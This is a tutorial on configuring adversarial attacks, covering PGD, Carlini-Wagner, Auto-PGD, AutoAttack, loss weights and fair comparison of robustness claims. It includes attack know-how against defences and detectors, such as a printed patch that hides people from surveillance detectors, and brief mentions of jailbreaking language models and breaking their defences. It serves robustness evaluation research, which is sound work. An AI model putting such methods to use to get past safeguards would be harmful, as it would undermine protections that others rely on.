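# Choosing hyperparameters and illustrative examples in adversarial attack research

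## What an attack paper claims, and which choices its results depend on

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for an input, or for a change to training data or to a model, that makes a machine-learning system fail in a chosen way. In the best-studied case, image classification, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and alters its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network labels it wrongly. Researchers publish attacks to expose weaknesses, test defences and propose better ways of searching. The results they report come from an optimisation that they had to configure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for people who test defences, that different configurations of the same attack can change its success rate by an order of magnitude.

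### The attack as an optimisation

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the weights of the network. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the input to raise it, a problem that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as

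$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. A common choice of $\mathcal{S}$ lets each pixel move by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation limit. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so attackers climb towards a solution in small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent:

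$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so each pixel moves by the same amount $\alpha$, the learning rate or step size. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back into the allowed set. For a per-pixel limit, this means clipping any pixel that has moved too far. The attacker repeats this for a chosen number of steps, and may start again from other random points inside $\mathcal{S}$ and keep the best result.

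The experimenter must choose a learning rate, a number of steps, a number of restarts and a loss, though some newer attacks adjust the step size automatically. Restarts made little difference on the networks that Mądry and colleagues examined. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This result is reassuring for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on two small image datasets, but it is much weaker evidence about a new defence that alters the network and may leave it with useless gradients. Carlini and colleagues accordingly do not accept an attack with default settings as a sufficient test of such a defence.

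The other common formulation looks for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted the network to output a target class $t$, but that requirement is too non-linear for an optimiser to handle as a constraint. They replaced it with a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs $t$, and then solved

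$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

This is distortion plus weight times misclassification loss. $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between the original and the altered image, the constraint keeps every pixel value valid, and $c$ is the loss weight. Of the seven candidates for $f$ that Carlini and Wagner tried, the one they found most effective was

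$$f(x') = \Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t\Big)^{+},$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Once the target class leads, the term vanishes and the optimiser has only the distortion left to reduce. If $c$ is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image nearly untouched and fail. On handwritten digits the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1; above 1 it always succeeded, but less effectively, since the goal is a small change.

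Papers differ in which term the weight multiplies. Szegedy and colleagues, who had used a similar objective earlier, multiplied the distortion by the constant, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) do the same in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Raising the weight in their notation favours a small change, whereas raising Carlini and Wagner's $c$ favours misclassification. Anyone copying a value from another paper has to check which term it multiplies.

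An attack's objective can also include extra terms. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacked a detector that flagged improbable-looking images. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial images. When they added a weighted term that rewarded images to which the detector's model assigned high likelihood, the detector caught none of the resulting adversarial images.

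A *setting* is one complete choice of all these quantities. It usually includes more of them than the formulas suggest. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package of standard attacks, lists the learning rate, the initial $c$, the number of search steps over $c$, the number of iterations per step, and a "confidence" margin by which the wrong class must win. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the choice of loss matters most, because even a perfect optimiser can fail with a poor loss. Tuning the learning rate cannot fix a loss whose higher values do not reliably mean a stronger attack.

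### What the numbers measure

Suppose $d_x$ is the size of the change with which an attack fools the model on input $x$, with $d_x = \infty$ if it never does. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks under common conditions, define the attack success rate on a test set $D$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{I}(d_x \le \varepsilon),$$

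where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is then

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = 1 - \mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, robust accuracy is the model's ordinary accuracy, so inputs the model gets wrong without any attack count as successes. Other researchers attack only the inputs that the model classifies correctly. If a model has 80% ordinary accuracy and an attack breaks half of its correct answers, robust accuracy is 40% either way, but the success rate is 60% under the definition above and 50% under the narrower one. Subtracting robust accuracy from 1 also counts any wrong label as a success. A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, can have a low success rate on a model with no robustness.

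The word "budget" also needs care, because researchers use it for quantities with different roles. The perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, so researchers should not tune it. If a defence paper claims robustness to changes with a Euclidean norm of at most 1.5, then in Carlini and colleagues' view a larger change does not break the defence, even if it is interesting.

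The *attack budget* limits the steps, restarts, model queries and computation that one run of the attack may use. A step count alone can understate the computation. Cinà and colleagues point out that one iteration may need two passes through the network, and that some attacks perform restarts or hyperparameter searches internally during a run. A tight attack budget is hard to justify for most defences, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

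The *tuning budget* is the computation used to choose the setting, which depends on how many settings the experimenter tries, for how many steps each, and on how many inputs. Trying 20 settings for 100 steps each on 50 images takes 100,000 image-steps, none of which appear in a description of the final run. However, the usual Carlini–Wagner procedure searches for a good $c$ separately for every image, so that part of the tuning happens inside the attack and counts toward the attack budget.

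### Attacks that search afresh and attacks trained once

Projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack are per-input attacks, which run a new search for every image. With a trained attack, the attacker optimises once on a dataset and then applies the result to inputs outside that dataset. Examples include printed patches and networks that generate perturbations. The simplest example is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any image.

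*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes patterns computed from 10,000 training images and tested on a separate 50,000. On two of the networks, the pattern changed the predicted label of more than 90% of the test images. For a different network, GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images still changed the label of more than 30%.

Whether it is cheating to optimise an attack on the scored images depends on the type of attack. A per-input attack is supposed to optimise on the image it is scored on, because a real attacker would have that image too. For a trained attack, doing so would be like training a classifier on its test set.

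### Four claims, and the selection each one allows

An attack result can support the claim that a failure exists, that a model or defence has a certain robustness, that one attack is better than another, or that a trained attack works on new inputs. A way of selecting hyperparameters or examples that is harmless for one of these claims can invalidate the evidence for another.

One success is enough to show that a failure exists. The experimenter may try a thousand images, every target class and any number of settings, then present the single case that worked, provided that it respects the stated perturbation limit. Such a search can find failures that random testing would miss. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. But one success does not show how often the failure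 occurs. Carlini and Wagner separated the question of whether an attack can succeed from the question of how often it does by reporting results for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest.

A claim about robustness concerns the worst an attacker could do within the limit. Uesato and colleagues show that any one attack gives only a lower bound on that worst case, so the robust accuracy measured with it is an upper bound on the true figure. For such a claim, the experimenter may take the strongest result for each input separately, because a real attacker can also try many settings and needs only one to work. Suppose one setting breaks 60 images out of 100, and another breaks 50, including 20 that survived the first. Together they break 80 (the union success), so robust accuracy is 20%, whereas the better setting alone would have given 40%.

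Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built this rule into AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and keeps the worst outcome for each input. They fixed every hyperparameter in advance so that users don't have to tune them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a 2026 paper on privacy and robustness, still uses AutoAttack, running it on 1,024 validation images per model.

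Fixed attack settings protect against carelessness, but they may not be enough. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already been tested with attacks meant to be specific to them, and concluded that no automatic procedure can replace tuning the attack to the defence at hand. A standard ensemble is still useful because it gives every model the same minimum test, but the accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

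Comparing two attacks is more demanding because both results must be fair. Each attack should get an equal tuning budget, under the same limit, attack budget and definition of success. Cinà and colleagues complain that researchers routinely show a new attack beating earlier ones when the attacks were run with different hyperparameters and numbers of passes through the model. When they tested 102 implementations under the same conditions, only a very few outperformed the rest.

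The definition of success can distort a comparison as much as the tuning can. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a comparison of two jailbreak methods, which try to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. The reported success rates were 0.89 and 0.31. For the method with the higher rate, the experimenters sampled 392 responses to each request and scored the most promising one; for the other, they scored a single response after 500 steps of optimisation. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 responses is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. The two rates measure different things, so their difference cannot establish which method is better.

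Some papers do report how they tuned rival methods. *SORA* (2026), which compares methods for training robust models, states that hyperparameter search for many of the rival methods took at least as long as the search for its own. Search time is a rough measure of tuning, but reporting it at least lets readers see which methods any imbalance favors.

A trained attack needs a held-out report set, meaning inputs that the experimenter used neither to optimise the attack nor to choose its settings. The second condition is easier to break. For example, a team might train a patch on one group of images, compare twenty learning rates on another, and publish the best score from that second group. The second group has then become a tuning set, and the published score will tend to be too high because the best of twenty scores is partly due to luck. Similarly, an experimenter who tuned the attack on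 one network needs to test it on others to show that it works more widely.

### Why the same fault flatters different papers

Let $s$ be the success rate that an attack would reach with its best setting. Weak tuning lowers the published rate by some amount $w$. Reporting only the luckiest result raises it by some amount $g$. The published figure is then roughly

$$s - w + g.$$

When an attack fails because it is poorly tuned, the failure counts as robust accuracy and makes the defence look stronger than it is. Uesato and colleagues re-tested a denoising defence that had kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images made for the undefended network. When they ran gradient descent through the denoiser and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. They changed the attack itself, which is a bigger change than adjusting its learning rate, but in both cases a weak search can make a model look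 robust. A stronger search does not always overturn the result. An adversarially trained network had 47% accuracy under a gradient-based attack and did no worse against their gradient-free alternative.

The problem persists with newer systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the language-model defences it covers, although the rates in the original evaluations were near zero.

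Researchers who propose a new attack have an incentive to tune it well, but they also benefit from tuning rival attacks poorly and from reporting their own results selectively, whether by choosing the best of many runs or the most striking images. Suppose two attacks would both reach a 70% success rate with careful tuning. If the researchers run the rival at its defaults and get 55%, then publish their own luckiest result, 75%, they report a 20-point gap between two equally good attacks. A defence paper that used the rival at those same defaults would report 45% robust accuracy for a model whose true figure is at most 30%.

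Tramèr and colleagues observe that attack papers usually report targeted attacks and defence papers untargeted ones, because each choice makes the paper's result stronger. An attack that can force a particular wrong label can also force some wrong label, and a model that resists every wrong label also resists any particular one. Each choice is legitimate for the claim it supports, but the resulting success rates are not directly comparable.

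## Choosing the learning rate, the number of steps and the restarts

Once an experimenter has picked a loss for projected gradient descent, three hyperparameters remain, and it is best to set the learning rate first, then the number of steps, then the number of restarts.

### The order of work

It helps to choose the learning rate first and to write it as a multiple of the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$, so that the same grid works for any limit. Logarithmic spacing suits this grid because doubling a small step can matter as much as doubling a large one, and an evenly spaced grid would put nearly all its trials at the large end. A sensible first grid is $2\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon/2$, $\varepsilon/4$, $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/25$ and $\varepsilon/100$, which Croce and Hein tried in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free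 attacks*.

A per-pixel limit of $\varepsilon$ bounds the useful range of learning rates. Each pixel can lie anywhere in a band of width $2\varepsilon$, so a step of $2\varepsilon$ followed by clipping moves it to an edge of the band from any starting point. A longer step has the same effect. A run of $N$ steps of size $\alpha$ moves a pixel by at most $N\alpha$, so if $N\alpha$ is less than $2\varepsilon$, the attack can't move a pixel from one edge of the band to the other. With 100 steps, any learning rate below $\varepsilon/50$ is too small to cross the band.

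A sweep whose best value lies at the end of the grid should be rerun on a wider grid, since the optimum may lie outside. Even careful researchers skip this step. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic search in which the learning rate could range from 8/255 to 10. For two of its nine models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the top-ranked setting had a learning rate of exactly 8/255. For one of three models trained on the larger photographs of ImageNet, it was exactly 10. A wider range might have produced stronger attacks in all three cases. The exception is a grid that ends at $2\varepsilon$ in the per-pixel attack, because larger steps change nothing. If $2\varepsilon$ gives the best result there, that is a reason to suspect a problem with the model itself, as the results for Auto-PGD below suggest.

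The next step is to plot the average loss and the success rate against the number of steps for the best one or two learning rates, keeping the best result so far for each image. The run should be long enough for both curves to flatten. The success rate changes only when an image crosses into a wrong class, so it can stay flat while the attack is still progressing on the remaining images. The average loss can keep rising because of images that the attack has already broken. If doubling the run adds successes in the second half, the first half was too short. The best learning rate depends on the length of the run, so the leading candidates need to be compared again at the final length.

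Add restarts last. If one run breaks a given image with probability $p$, then $R$ independent runs break it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^R.$$

If each run of an attack independently breaks an image with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs breaks it is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1$, this is 41% after five runs and 88% after twenty. Restarts therefore help with images that the attack breaks only some of the time, but help very little when $p$ is close to zero. Researchers can count how many new images each restart breaks, and stop when several restarts in a row have added none.

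Restarts often gain little on robust models. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) tested 64 such models with Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. On the 17 models trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, going from one run of 100 steps to five raised the success rate by 0.07 to 0.36 percentage points. The paper also proposes an attack that uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard technique for badly scaled problems, to change the search direction by combining each gradient with earlier ones. A single run of this attack matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three-quarters of the 64 models. In the example plotted, Auto-PGD's success rate levels off early, while the new attack's is still rising at the end. A flat curve, even one confirmed by restarts,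 therefore shows only that this particular search has stopped improving.

Finally, the routine is worth repeating for every model. When Mura and colleagues tuned plain gradient descent with the same loss and schedule on nine CIFAR-10 models, the chosen learning rates ranged from 0.031 to 0.30. Some of that spread may be noise, because several rates can work about equally well on one model. But a rate copied from another model could still be wrong by a factor of ten, and an error that large ruins some attacks.

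### Checks with a known right answer

A sweep compares settings only with one another, so even the best one may be bad. In some other tests, the experimenter knows the answer beforehand.

With no perturbation limit, an attack should reach a 100% success rate, because the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, including one that the model already puts in a different class. If the attack succeeds on only 80% of inputs, the search has failed on the other 20% even though a solution exists for each of them. Its failures under a tight limit, where solutions are harder to find, are therefore not reliable evidence that no solution exists.

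The success rate should also never fall as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does. If it does fall, the most likely cause is a learning rate that suited the smaller limit but not the larger one. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. If it does worse, the extra steps are moving the input in the wrong direction.

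It also helps to count how many entries of the gradient are exactly zero. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class. When $p_y$ is extremely close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel doesn't change at any learning rate. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which this happened for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the model's decisions. Without such rescaling, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.67%, just below the model's ordinary accuracy of 81.30%. With a targeted attack and a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy to 41.16%.

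The next check is to run an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps a change if the model's scores get worse. Square Attack has less information than a gradient attack, so if it leaves lower robust accuracy, the gradient search must have missed some adversarial examples. Croce and Hein tested one defence that makes the network's output jump abruptly as the input changes. The better of the two Auto-PGD attacks left 32.34% robust accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.44%. With twice the queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reached 8.0% on a subset of 500 images, so the run that gave 20.44% had also missed many adversarial examples. Square Attack also did better than Auto-PGD on nearly all of the handwritten-digit models in the same evaluation, usually by a few points, so a better result from Square Attack doesn't necessarily mean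 that the defence is unusual.

### How much a bad setting costs

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured how much worse attacks perform when parts of a thorough search are removed. Their new attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original photograph. Its only hyperparameter is the trust region, which limits the length of each step. They ran this attack, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack for 1,000 steps with eight hyperparameter values, repeating each five times. The baseline for each attack was the smallest successful change to each image across these forty runs.

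Using one hyperparameter value instead of eight, but still with five repetitions, reduced performance by about 4%. Using one value and one repetition reduced it by 15% to 19%. All three attacks showed this pattern, so here repeated runs helped more than extra values. The sweep is still necessary, because the 4% appears to be the loss from keeping only a well-chosen value, which researchers must first find. When Brendel and colleagues used one value for all the models, the Carlini–Wagner attack lost a further 16%, while their own attack lost nothing more.

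Setting the learning rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack an order of magnitude away from its best value lowered performance by almost 50%, and larger errors made the attack fail completely. Projected gradient descent was less sensitive, but its performance still dropped sharply when the learning rate was too small. A newly proposed attack lost less than 15% when its trust region was wrong by two orders of magnitude, though this comparison is between different hyperparameters of different attacks and comes from the paper that proposed the new attack. Still, the Carlini–Wagner figures are a good reason to distrust any result obtained with an unchecked learning rate.

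Library defaults are the most common source of such rates. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) ran four standard attacks with library default settings on nine defended models and kept the best of the four for each model. They then tuned the same four attacks with an automatic search, keeping the losses fixed. Tuning lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average. The largest drop was 17.7 points, from 35.0% to 17.3%, though the paper's text gives it as 17.3 points. The drop was 0.3 points or less on three of the nine models, one of which was an ordinary adversarially trained network.

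The tuned attacks typically took more than 60 steps of about $\varepsilon/10$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit, instead of the default 40 steps of $\varepsilon/40$. The default steps add up to $\varepsilon$, which is half the width of a pixel's allowed range, so a pixel that starts at the wrong edge can't reach the other one even if every step goes the right way. Sixty steps of $\varepsilon/10$ add up to $6\varepsilon$, which leaves room to change direction several times.

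There is also a limit to how much tuning can improve an attack. Brendel and colleagues ran a large hyperparameter search for projected gradient descent on an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, and the tuned attack left the network with 60.1% accuracy. The same attack with Adam, an optimiser that scales each coordinate's step by its recent gradients, reduced accuracy to 53.4%, and their boundary-following attack reduced it to 49.1%. No learning rate in their search closed the 11-point gap between plain projected gradient descent and the boundary-following attack.

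### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein attribute much of this trouble to the fixed step size. Large steps explore well but overshoot good solutions, while small steps refine a solution but may stay in a poor region for the whole run. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them only when progress stalls. With $N$ steps in total, it works as follows.

1. Set the learning rate to $2\varepsilon$. At each step, take three-quarters of the usual projected gradient move and add one-quarter of the previous move. This carry-over is called momentum.
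2. Pause at checkpoints. The first comes 22% of the way through the run. Each interval after that is shorter than the last by 3% of the run, but never shorter than 6% of it. For $N = 100$ the pauses come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. At each checkpoint, halve the learning rate if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last one. Halve it also if the last checkpoint left the rate unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then.
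4. After any halving, go back to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

In a run of 100 steps, the first halving happens at step 22 if the loss rose in 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps. Eight halvings would bring the learning rate down to $\varepsilon/128$. The other halving condition detects cycles. Three small rises followed by one large fall can leave the attack where it started, yet would pass a test that only counted rises. The user chooses only $N$, and because the checkpoints are fractions of the run, a longer run has a longer exploration period.

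To compare this rule with fixed steps, Croce and Hein used 43 models trained to resist per-pixel changes. They ran projected gradient descent with and without momentum at three step sizes, $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$. All six versions had the same budget as Auto-PGD, 100 steps and five restarts. The experiment covered three losses: cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss from the previous section without its cut-off at zero, and a new one called the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

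$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $Z_{\pi_1}$ and $Z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. The division removes the scale of the scores, which caused the vanishing gradients described earlier.

| Loss | Average robust accuracy, fixed step of $\varepsilon/4$ with momentum | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six fixed versions |
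|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The last column compares Auto-PGD on each model with whichever of six attacks did best there. Auto-PGD still won on about three-quarters of the models or more. Its average gain over the best single fixed version is modest, between 0.8 and 1.9 points, and smaller than the 4.4 points that the fixed version gains from replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses. The averages don't show that the best fixed step changed from model to model, with large differences between step sizes. An experimenter who used one fixed step throughout would have done badly on some of the 43 models.

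With the Carlini–Wagner and DLR losses, a fixed step beat Auto-PGD by more than one point only where the extreme step of $2\varepsilon$ beat every other step size. On most other models, that step was much worse than the smaller ones. Croce and Hein think the defences where it won probably distort the loss so badly that something closer to a random search works better than following the gradient carefully. The geometry fits their explanation, because without momentum a step of $2\varepsilon$ puts every pixel with a non-zero gradient at one edge of its band, so the attack jumps between extreme images and never refines anything in between. AutoAttack did much better on those defences than any fixed step. It combines two forms of Auto-PGD with Square Attack and a boundary-seeking attack, which this kind of distortion affects less.

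Auto-PGD is parameter-free for its users, but its checkpoints are placed using three hand-chosen constants, 22%, 3% and 6%. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) re-tuned these constants inside their own conjugate-gradient attack on five CIFAR-10 models. Their values were 43%, 24% and 8%, which roughly doubles the first period of exploration. The effect on robust accuracy ranged from a rise of 0.01 points, which means a slightly weaker attack, to a fall of 0.21, so the original constants evidently don't need to be exact. The finished attack, which also changes the search direction, beat Auto-PGD on most of 30 robust models. It did worse on a few models that combine two networks, which is one more reason to run several attacks.

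### Searching over the loss, the optimiser and the schedule

Auto-PGD replaces the sweep with a rule. The alternative is to automate the sweep and include the choices that experimenters usually make by habit. Mura and colleagues did this for the fast minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that fools the model. At each step, the attack lowers its limit on the size of the change if the image already fools the model, raises it if not, and then moves the image along the gradient. One run gives the size of the smallest change it found for each image, and the experimenter can use these sizes to calculate robust accuracy at any limit.

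They allowed three losses (cross-entropy, DLR and a plain difference of scores) and three optimisers (gradient descent, Adam and a variant of Adam). Gradient descent also needed a schedule, which lowered the learning rate either along a cosine curve or whenever an image stopped improving. For each of the twelve resulting combinations, they ran 32 trials on tuning images, aiming for the smallest median change. The first eight trials spread over the whole range of hyperparameters. The remaining 24 used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next trial where the model predicts an improvement or its predictions are still very uncertain. They timed 32 trials on 128 images at about 263 seconds, so all twelve combinations would take a little under an hour per model.

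They then measured the results on 1,000 separate images for each dataset. On all 12 models, the top-ranked combination lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than the original attack with its default settings, so the search is worth an hour for anyone running that attack. The most frequent winner, which came first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models, was close to the original. It used gradient descent with a cosine schedule, but with DLR in place of the plain difference of scores and with tuned hyperparameters.

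The evidence against Auto-PGD is weaker. Mura and colleagues report beating it on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. But the CIFAR-10 count uses whichever of their three top-ranked combinations did best on the report images. The top-ranked combination alone won on four models, tied on one and lost on four. Its wins ranged from a single image in a thousand to 1.4 points. On ImageNet the top-ranked combination won on all three models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Auto-PGD ran without restarts here, but its score was the better of its results with two loss functions. Overall, the twelve tuned combinations were roughly level with Auto-PGD, which needs no tuning, with a small advantage on ImageNet. The minimum-norm attack does give the whole curve of robust accuracy in one run, while Auto-PGD has to repeat its search at several perturbation limits to get the same information.

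### Fixed attacks or adapted ones

Fixing the settings in advance prevents a team from leaving the learning rate untuned to make its defence look strong. It also means that two teams testing the same model should get nearly the same number. When Yao and colleagues sampled settings on one adversarially trained model, the scores of ordinary projected gradient descent varied widely, while those of Auto-PGD were very stable. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models without random components, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 points on 13 models and 30 points on 8. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published result, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

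Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an attack has to fit the defence. According to Yao and colleagues, an expert using Tramèr and colleagues' method starts from a standard attack and tunes it, but also replaces parts of the network that block the gradient and chooses a loss that suits the defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed nine different losses to break thirteen defences. An attack designed before a defence exists can't include a response to that particular defence.

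Yao and colleagues tried to automate the expert's work. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches over attacks, hyperparameters, losses and changes to the network, and builds a sequence in which each attack targets the images on which the earlier ones failed. They compared it with AutoAttack, which is a fixed set of attacks, on 24 defended models. The search improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points on five leading models from a public ranking, all based on adversarial training. The gain was 3 points or more on ten of the other models, all of which had a detector, a random component or something that obscures the gradient.

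The most striking case is a defence that rejects inputs on which the model has low confidence. AutoAttack left it at 77.64% robust accuracy, but the team that proposed the defence had already reduced this to 31.6% with its own attacks. Adaptive AutoAttack reached 39.54% with its usual sequence of three attacks and 26.87% with eight. The ten models are not a fair sample of published defences, since three of them combine an existing model with an extra defensive layer. The largest gains also needed longer sequences or more time per image. Still, the results show that AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy by tens of percentage points on defences it was not designed for.

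Even a search of this size doesn't replace an expert. Against another detector, it left 3.07% robust accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0% with an attack designed by hand. The winning attack was fairly weak, and it got past the detector because it did not make the model overconfident. This choice would be hard to foresee, and ranking attacks by their strength on ordinary models would have put it near the bottom. The language-model defences re-tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* also show that attacks need to be adapted to the defence.

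The two sides disagree less than this contrast suggests, because Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and say explicitly that it is not the ultimate attack. For an ordinary network with a new training procedure, the evidence suggests that AutoAttack's figure is close to what a much broader search would find. If the defence adds a detector, randomness or a step that blocks gradients, the experimenter should treat that figure as a starting point and then try to break the defence by hand. Adapting the attack brings back the choices that fixed settings removed, but a claim of robustness already covers attacks adapted in this way.

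## Choosing loss weights

Many attacks have an objective with several terms, and the experimenter has to decide how much each term counts before tuning a learning rate. One term measures whether the model fails. The others keep the altered input usable, for example by holding it close to the original image. An attack on a text classifier may include a fluency term, such as how improbable the altered sentence is under a language model.

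Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, trained a printed patch that hides the person holding it from a person detector. They minimised

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}.$$

$L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, where objectness is the detector's confidence that some object is present. $L_{\text{nps}}$, the non-printability score, adds up the distance from each patch pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. $L_{\text{tv}}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for a smooth patch and high for a noisy one.

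### Why the total loss cannot choose the weights

Trying several weights and keeping the one with the lowest total loss fails because the weight sets the scale of the total. In the Carlini–Wagner objective, $\mathcal{D} + c \cdot f$, the misclassification loss $f$ is never negative, so raising $c$ can't lower the total for any change to the input. The lowest total the optimiser can reach can't fall either, so the smallest weight tried always gives the lowest total or ties for it. As $c$ approaches zero, this method selects an attack that leaves the input unchanged, with a total close to zero and no successes.

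The choice has to rest on outcomes measured without the weights, such as the success rate and the size of the change. Even then, averaging the distortion over only the successful attacks can mislead, because it leaves out the failures. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack with only 100 steps per image, aimed at the hardest target class for each handwritten digit. With one fixed $c$, the mean distortion of the successful attacks was 2.61, close to the 2.54 of a search with up to 90,000 steps. But the fixed-weight attack succeeded on only 31.7% of the images, while the long search succeeded on all of them. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by reporting the median distortion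 and counting every failure as infinite distortion.

A weight also depends on how the paper writes the term it multiplies. Thys and colleagues sum their printability and smoothness terms over the pixels, whereas *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) divides both by the number of pixels. On a patch of 200 by 160 pixels, the same weight is 32,000 times as strong in the first form as in the second. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, makes the general point that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it only weighs one quantity against others that may have different units.

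### One weight for two inputs

A toy attack with a single number to optimise shows what goes wrong. Let $d$ be the size of the change, and let $g$ measure how strongly a change of that size pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The attack minimises

$$d^2 + c \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - g d)$$

and succeeds once $gd$ reaches 1, so the least distortion that works is $1/g$. Until then the slope of the objective is $2d - cg$, and the optimiser comes to rest at $d = cg/2$ if it hasn't succeeded by that point. It can therefore succeed only if $c$ is at least $2/g^2$. An input with $g = 1$ needs $c = 2$, and one with $g = 0.1$ needs $c = 200$. With a smaller weight, no number of steps will help.

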